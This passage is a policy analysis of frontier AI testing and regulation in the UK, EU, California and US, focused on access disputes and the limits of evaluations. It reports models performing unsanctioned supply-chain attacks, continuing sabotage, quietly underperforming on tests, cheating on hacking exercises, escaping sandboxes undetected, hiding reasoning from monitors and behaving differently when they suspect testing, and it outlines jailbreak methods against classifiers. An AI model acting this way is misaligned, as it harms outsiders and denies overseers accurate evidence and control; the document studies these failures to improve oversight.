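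A government can sometimes restrict access to a model without the developer's agreement. CSIS reports that on 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. The directive, issued without a frontier AI law, was probably the most forceful action any government had taken against a frontier model. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

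### How Britain lost access

The June directive also worried British politicians. On 7 July, a House of Commons committee warned that Britain could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", as Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports. The committee asked ministers to explain how the country would depend less on foreign companies and governments for important AI systems.

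The warning came true within three months. In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. A senior official said the office made the request "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated aim was to make American systems secure before partners received them.

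Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying the model was available only to certain US organizations. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), reports that AISI would not get access to the companies' new models were its second setback of the month.

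AISI could at least test the models released on 22 September as a customer, presumably with the companies' safeguards switched on. It couldn't examine Mythos 5.1 at all, even though a model restricted because of its abilities is the kind a security institute most needs to see.

The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the first press report of the request and the news of the reversal. Anthropic had begun withholding Mythos 5.1 before those 17 days, so AISI's gap in access to the company's models was longer.

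A British law requiring access would not have solved this problem. A developer might have had to choose between a legal duty in Britain and a request from its own government, the US, which can back its requests with export controls. Britain could have fined the company or restricted its sales, but the company would probably have seen more risk in defying the US government. A law would help more against a developer that refused for its own reasons.

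### Who could displace California's law

Companies have little reason to leave California to avoid SB 53, since it applies to developers wherever they are based. The greater risk to the law is that Congress could preempt it, meaning replace or block it with federal law. The president can't repeal a state law by executive order. But a December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous, CSIS reports.

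Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. The White House later proposed a narrower restriction. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the proposal would stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but let them enforce general laws against fraud and other harm to consumers.

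The most detailed federal text is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would preempt state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this language could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would set federal requirements for frontier models in their place.

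LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. That order seems sensible, because a weak federal law would do more harm if it also removed the Illinois audit before any company had undergone it.

Preemption on the White House's terms might not end California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the state brought it under general laws. But the state would lose the incident reports, whistleblower protections and duty to publish a framework that SB 53 provides. Without the publication duty, the general laws could also become weaker, because companies might publish fewer promises for the attorney general to compare with their conduct.

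In September, senators were negotiating another bill that would override state AI laws. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests and had published no text by 14 September. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the talks were the most likely route to legislation in 2026 but were already in difficulty.

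SB 53 remained in force in early December. Any federal bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### A federal test that could not stop a release

Federal testing in the United States is still voluntary. An executive order in June set up a framework under which companies can give the government their models before release. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The administration has since become less opposed to mandatory rules. The Straits Times reports that on 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

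OpenAI proposed a stronger system in June. Developers would have to submit frontier models to CAISI before release, and the new federal rules would preempt state laws on the same risks. But CAISI wouldn't be able to block a release, whatever it found. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that if CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the results.

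The deadline makes the rule's effectiveness depend on whether CAISI has enough staff to finish its tests in time. Suppose the law gave CAISI 30 days for each test and five developers submitted models in the same month. If CAISI had enough staff for only two thorough tests, the other three developers could release their models before CAISI had finished testing them. Competing developers often release models close together, so this could happen regularly.

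OpenAI's plan would still improve on the present system. A company could no longer refuse to let CAISI test a model, and officials would have time to prepare for a danger even if they couldn't prevent it. A company that released a model after a bad result would also find it hard to claim later that it hadn't known the risk. Khan argues that whether this puts pressure on companies depends on liability, where victims or the government could make them pay for severe harm. OpenAI supports liability in principle, but its plan doesn't say how it would work.

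Khan also worries that state rules could end before working federal rules replace them. Congress could preempt state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for some of the risks, including loss of control. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was ready.

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In July, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. It cited the Hugging Face breach. Both proposals go well beyond SB 53, so a federal law that displaced California's could be stricter, and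 preemption doesn't always benefit the companies.

### Whether fear of legislation keeps companies cooperating

Developers in Britain don't seem to cooperate with voluntary testing mainly because they fear that refusing would lead to legislation. If they did, cooperation should have weakened as legislation became less likely. But ministers never introduced the binding law they had promised in 2024, and AISI still had early access to three leading developers' models in July 2026. AISI lost access in September, although nothing had happened in Parliament to make the companies less afraid, and regained it when the White House changed its mind.

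American experience supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Anthropic and OpenAI already had testing agreements with CAISI while the administration openly opposed regulation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them after Mythos appeared in April, when the White House was briefly considering a formal review before release. Fear of a mandatory system may have encouraged those three. Anthropic's decision to share Mythos with the EU about two months before the Commission's powers began also fits that explanation, but Anthropic could equally have shared it because a long negotiation had ended.

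OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked Congress for mandatory testing, so avoiding it is probably not their main reason to cooperate with voluntary testing. They might still fear worse rules, such as fifty different state systems, and see voluntary testing as a way to influence federal law. They also get free help from government specialists and a good relationship with a government that can restrict their exports.

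xAI is a useful comparison. It agreed to let CAISI test its models before release but wasn't among the developers that Narayan named as giving AISI early access. Neither institute could compel it. The US government is xAI's home government and can affect its business in many ways, while Britain has much less to offer or threaten. British ministers can therefore expect continued access from companies that already find AISI useful, as long as Washington allows it, but they have little hold over a developer that has never taken part.

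## Whether testing a model changes how it behaves

Early access lets AISI find faults in a model, but the model's behavior doesn't improve until the developer acts on them. A test constrains a model only if it reveals a fault, the developer learns of it and fixes the model or holds it back, and someone checks that the fix worked.

| Link | European Union | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
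| A test reveals the fault | The company must test, usually alongside an external evaluator; the AI Office can run its own tests | The company runs the tests its framework promises | AISI tests the model if the company agrees |
| The developer learns of it | From its own tests, the evaluator or the AI Office | From its own tests | From AISI or its own tests |
| The developer fixes the model or holds it back | It must, if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria; the Commission can also order it to | It must only if its framework says so | It decides for itself |
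| Someone checks the fix | The company must repeat its assessment; the AI Office can test again | Nobody has to | AISI can test again if the company agrees |

Only the European Union has a legal power behind every link, but it has barely begun to use those powers. Most recorded cases of government tests leading to changes therefore come from Britain, where the third link depends on the company's goodwill. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

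### Safeguards that testers broke and companies repaired

The best-documented fixes are to safeguards. In September 2025, AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and both companies published their own accounts.

Anthropic let British and American government testers attack early versions of its classifiers. The testers got forbidden material through by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed that flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, that encoded harmful exchanges so the classifiers didn't recognize them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because blocking that one code would not have stopped others.

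AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. In the United States, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

These cases show that testing can lead to changes in a product even when no law requires them. But the accounts come from the companies and the institutes, which all benefit from reporting success, and outsiders can't tell how many other findings led to no changes. The repairs were also easy to agree to, because patching a classifier takes a developer little work and doesn't stop it from selling the model. A company's readiness to make such repairs is therefore weak evidence that it would delay a release on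 AISI's advice.

AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. It covers two years of tests in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. According to the UK government's summary, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system still had weaknesses testers could exploit, and protection varied between companies.

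A 40-fold improvement can mean that a jailbreak that took ten minutes to find now takes almost seven hours. That will discourage a casual user but not a determined group, and once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds. The extra hours are also less of a deterrent if the search is automated. Two months after the report, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

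According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies decide what to release. The first claim fits the cases above, but the second is harder to confirm because neither the government nor the companies have pointed to a release that AISI's findings stopped.

Meanwhile, the models' abilities kept growing. Their success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Trends Report. In spring 2026 AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practicing attacks). By December, AISI had built a harder range called Zero Energy, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated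 $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

AISI also tests what models tend to do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, given the role of research assistant inside an AI company, would sabotage safety research. In AISI's earlier rounds of such tests, models often refused to help with safety research. In a later round, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

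That looks like a fault that Anthropic fixed, but it may have had its own reasons for fixing it, since customers dislike needless refusals. AISI found a different problem in the same round, when it tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

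OpenAI already knew that GPT-6 Astra was dangerous before AISI published its results. In the company's own tests, the model had built an attack that escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework, the first of its models to do so (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). In August 2026, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and promised to let government agencies test it.

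AISI wanted to know whether Astra would attack outsiders if it got stuck on a hacking exercise, as other models had done that summer. The institute had paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident in July, so it used simulations. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which used a tool called Petri. A second model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, played everything Astra dealt with, including websites, software and people.

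The team had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each five times. In every scenario, Astra had a legitimate exercise and a list of permitted targets, its earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Most scenarios opened with a compaction message, a summary that replaces an agent's full record of a long task when that record grows too long to keep. This let the team simulate many hours of failure without running them. The team turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and could read all of Astra's reasoning.

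In a typical attack, Astra noticed that the target used open-source software that existed outside the exercise. It looked up the software's maintainer, wrote malicious code, opened an account under a false name and asked the maintainer to accept the code. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first to win trust. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra tried to deliver the malicious code in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to solve a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

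The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often triggered this behavior in early testing. Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of those runs. It always got the same automatic reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Sometimes it did so after noting that no human had written the message.

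The team then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An operator can therefore prevent most of these attacks with little effort. But the model itself is unchanged, so it behaves as before if an operator forgets to include the sentence.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that the institute ran the test before the model's public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, included results from an early version of the test, so OpenAI knew of the fault by then. It released the model that month. AISI published the full results on 28 September, and Souly and colleagues report no change to the release or safeguards in response.

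That doesn't prove OpenAI ignored the finding. AISI thinks the classifiers it had switched off would probably have blocked much of the behavior, and OpenAI had tightened its controls in August because of its own tests. The company could reasonably have decided it had already dealt with the risk. Still, if OpenAI retrained the model or adjusted a classifier because of AISI's work, nobody outside the company can check whether the change helped.

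OpenAI and AISI also drew different conclusions about Astra. OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model follows its developers' intentions, found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI found Astra more than four times as likely as Sol to attempt a complete attack. Both can be right, because OpenAI's conclusion covers many kinds of situation, while AISI looked for one kind of misconduct in scenarios designed to bring it out. But anyone who read only OpenAI's overall result would have missed the problem, which is a good argument for the European requirement that an outsider also test the model.

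### When the model suspects a test

Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real. It correctly spotted some errors in the simulation and imagined others. In one run it decided that a file's fingerprint, a string of characters used to identify the file, must be fake because it thought the string had 63 characters. The string had 64, the correct number. Astra sometimes said it was attacking because it was in a simulation. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the attacks, but they can't say how many.

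Suspicion of testing was even more common in a later model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a version AISI tested before release considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. People use such tests to predict what a model will do for customers. If the model acts differently when it suspects a test, nearly all of the behavior AISI observed came from the wrong conditions for that prediction.

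Some invented numbers show how much information this can destroy. Suppose that AISI runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. If suspicion makes no difference, AISI can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below about 0.3%. If suspicion does make a difference, only the 40 runs without it are informative. The highest rate r that is still compatible with 40 clean runs, at the same confidence, is given by

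(1 − r)^40 = 0.05, so r ≈ 7%

In a million similar tasks, there could be up to about 3,000 failures under the first limit and about 70,000 under the second. Even the second limit may be too low, because a model can identify a task as a possible test without writing that down.

A model can wonder whether a situation is real and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2's suspicions changed how it behaved. Any careful agent might wonder about a scenario full of conveniently placed temptations. Anthropic has looked inside the model for signs of an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's audit found awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether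 this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Researchers can sometimes check whether a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. They locate the internal activity that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model's behavior changes, a technique known as steering. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab that tests models for developers, notes that steering was part of the work on Mythos Preview. Steering requires access to the model's internal workings, and Apollo argues that external evaluators will soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control without that access.

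The other obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic, but this is hard. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse than usual, if it decides that nobody there can get hurt. The UK AI Security Institute examined this after its July incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations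 where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation.

An evaluator learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. A model that attacks a stranger because it mistakes the stranger for part of a simulation is still dangerous. But if a model behaves perfectly when it suspects a test, the evaluator can't tell from that result whether it would behave as well if it saw no sign of one.

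If a developer retrains a model after a bad result and the new version passes the same test, the retraining may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the model to recognize the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

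### Whether capabilities are harder to hide

Defenders of testing can reply that this problem mainly affects tests of tendencies such as honesty, which a model can fake. A model can't fake breaking into a network. When GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, it showed that it had the ability to do so, whether or not it suspected a test. Many of the questions governments want answered are about capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and AISI's results remain useful for answering them.

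The reply holds when a model succeeds at a task but is weaker when it fails. Regulators and developers often need to know that a model can't do something, and a low score doesn't establish that. A model may hold back on purpose. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Testers may also stop too soon. AISI has shown that models solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a low limit makes a model look less capable than it is.

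Scores can also be too high because models cheat. AISI reports that a setup mistake made one of its hacking tests impossible, and that the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. A model that finds the answer this way hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure, though it has shown another skill that should worry the testers. AISI now uses a monitor to look for cheating but warns that the monitor may miss some.

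Even so, hiding a capability is harder than hiding a tendency. To hide a capability, a model has to fail every time, across many tasks and testers, because one success reveals it, whereas a model can look well behaved just by detecting when it's being tested. A sensible regulator would therefore trust a high capability score more than a low one, and would trust an alignment test that finds no problems least.

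### Monitoring models after release

Developers can also monitor what a model does for its customers. Customers' real tasks give the model fewer signs that it might be in a test, and monitoring can catch behavior that no tester thought to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that control should depend mainly on staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorization. Its analysis of Mythos Preview cites Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral tests. Anthropic found a higher rate in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy, which matter most for loss of control.

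Monitoring usually means that one model reviews another's actions, written reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One of those properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down can also do more planning that a monitor can't read.

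In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes came to about

0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of the total. AISI had turned the safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

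Reading the reasoning as well should help, but a model can learn to keep things out of it. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade a monitor that read only its reasoning, the monitor caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of the model hiding messages inside innocent text. The results therefore don't establish how often Astra would try to evade monitoring without being told to.

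Monitoring can therefore fill only part of the gap, and that part may be shrinking. Developers can monitor how a model is used on their own servers, but not how people use copies they have downloaded. Of the three regimes, only the European one requires developers to keep checking a model after release, and AISI has no right to see what a company's monitoring finds.

### Requiring the state of the art when the art is unreliable

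The EU's AI Act requires tests that reflect "the state of the art". This normally means the best available methods, but the best available alignment test may not be good enough to justify releasing a model. A company could run that test, find no misalignment, note that the model suspected it was being tested 96% of the time, and still meet its duty to evaluate. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better measurement tools, which would eventually solve the problem, but developers are releasing models in the meantime.

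Dropping the testing requirement until the science improves would mean losing capability results, which are often reliable, and test failures, which are informative even when the model may have recognized the test. It would also remove a reason for companies to pay for better methods.

A better response is to use the flexibility of the "state of the art" standard, which becomes more demanding as the science advances. In 2024 an evaluator could not reasonably have been expected to measure the effect of test awareness. By December 2026 developers were routinely measuring awareness, and at least one had used steering, so the AI Office could reasonably ask any provider that relies on an alignment test to report how often the model showed test awareness and how its behavior changed without it. Apollo Research's argument for deeper access supports the same approach. If evaluators need to see inside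 a model to produce a credible result, a test without that access is no longer state of the art. The Commission can already obtain this access for its own tests.

Companies would object to the rules changing, though the AI Office could answer much of that objection by publishing its expectations before enforcing them. Smaller providers may also lack the tools to examine their models' internal workings. That objection is harder to answer, but a provider of any size that can't tell whether its model changed its behavior because it was being tested has no strong evidence that the model is safe.

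Companies can also account for this doubt in the safety margin that the Code requires. If a clean result rules out only failure rates above 7%, when the company had hoped to rule out rates above 0.3%, the margin should grow, and the company should rely more on safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves. Souly and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Astra, calling sandboxing and monitoring "increasingly critical". These safeguards also have weaknesses, but officials can test a sandbox without knowing whether the model recognizes that it is being tested.

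Developers could also stop making the problem worse. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. A regulator that accepted this would ask about monitorability while the company was still deciding how to train its next model, because a test just before release can only show that the model has become harder to monitor.

California and Britain don't require a state-of-the-art evaluation, so they avoid the legal question, but they still face the practical problem that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. A Californian developer can promise in its framework to release a model only after a clean alignment test, keep that promise, and learn very little from the result. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may help. A company that advertised the clean result but left out that the model had suspected a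 test in nearly every run could find it hard to argue that it had described the risk in good faith.
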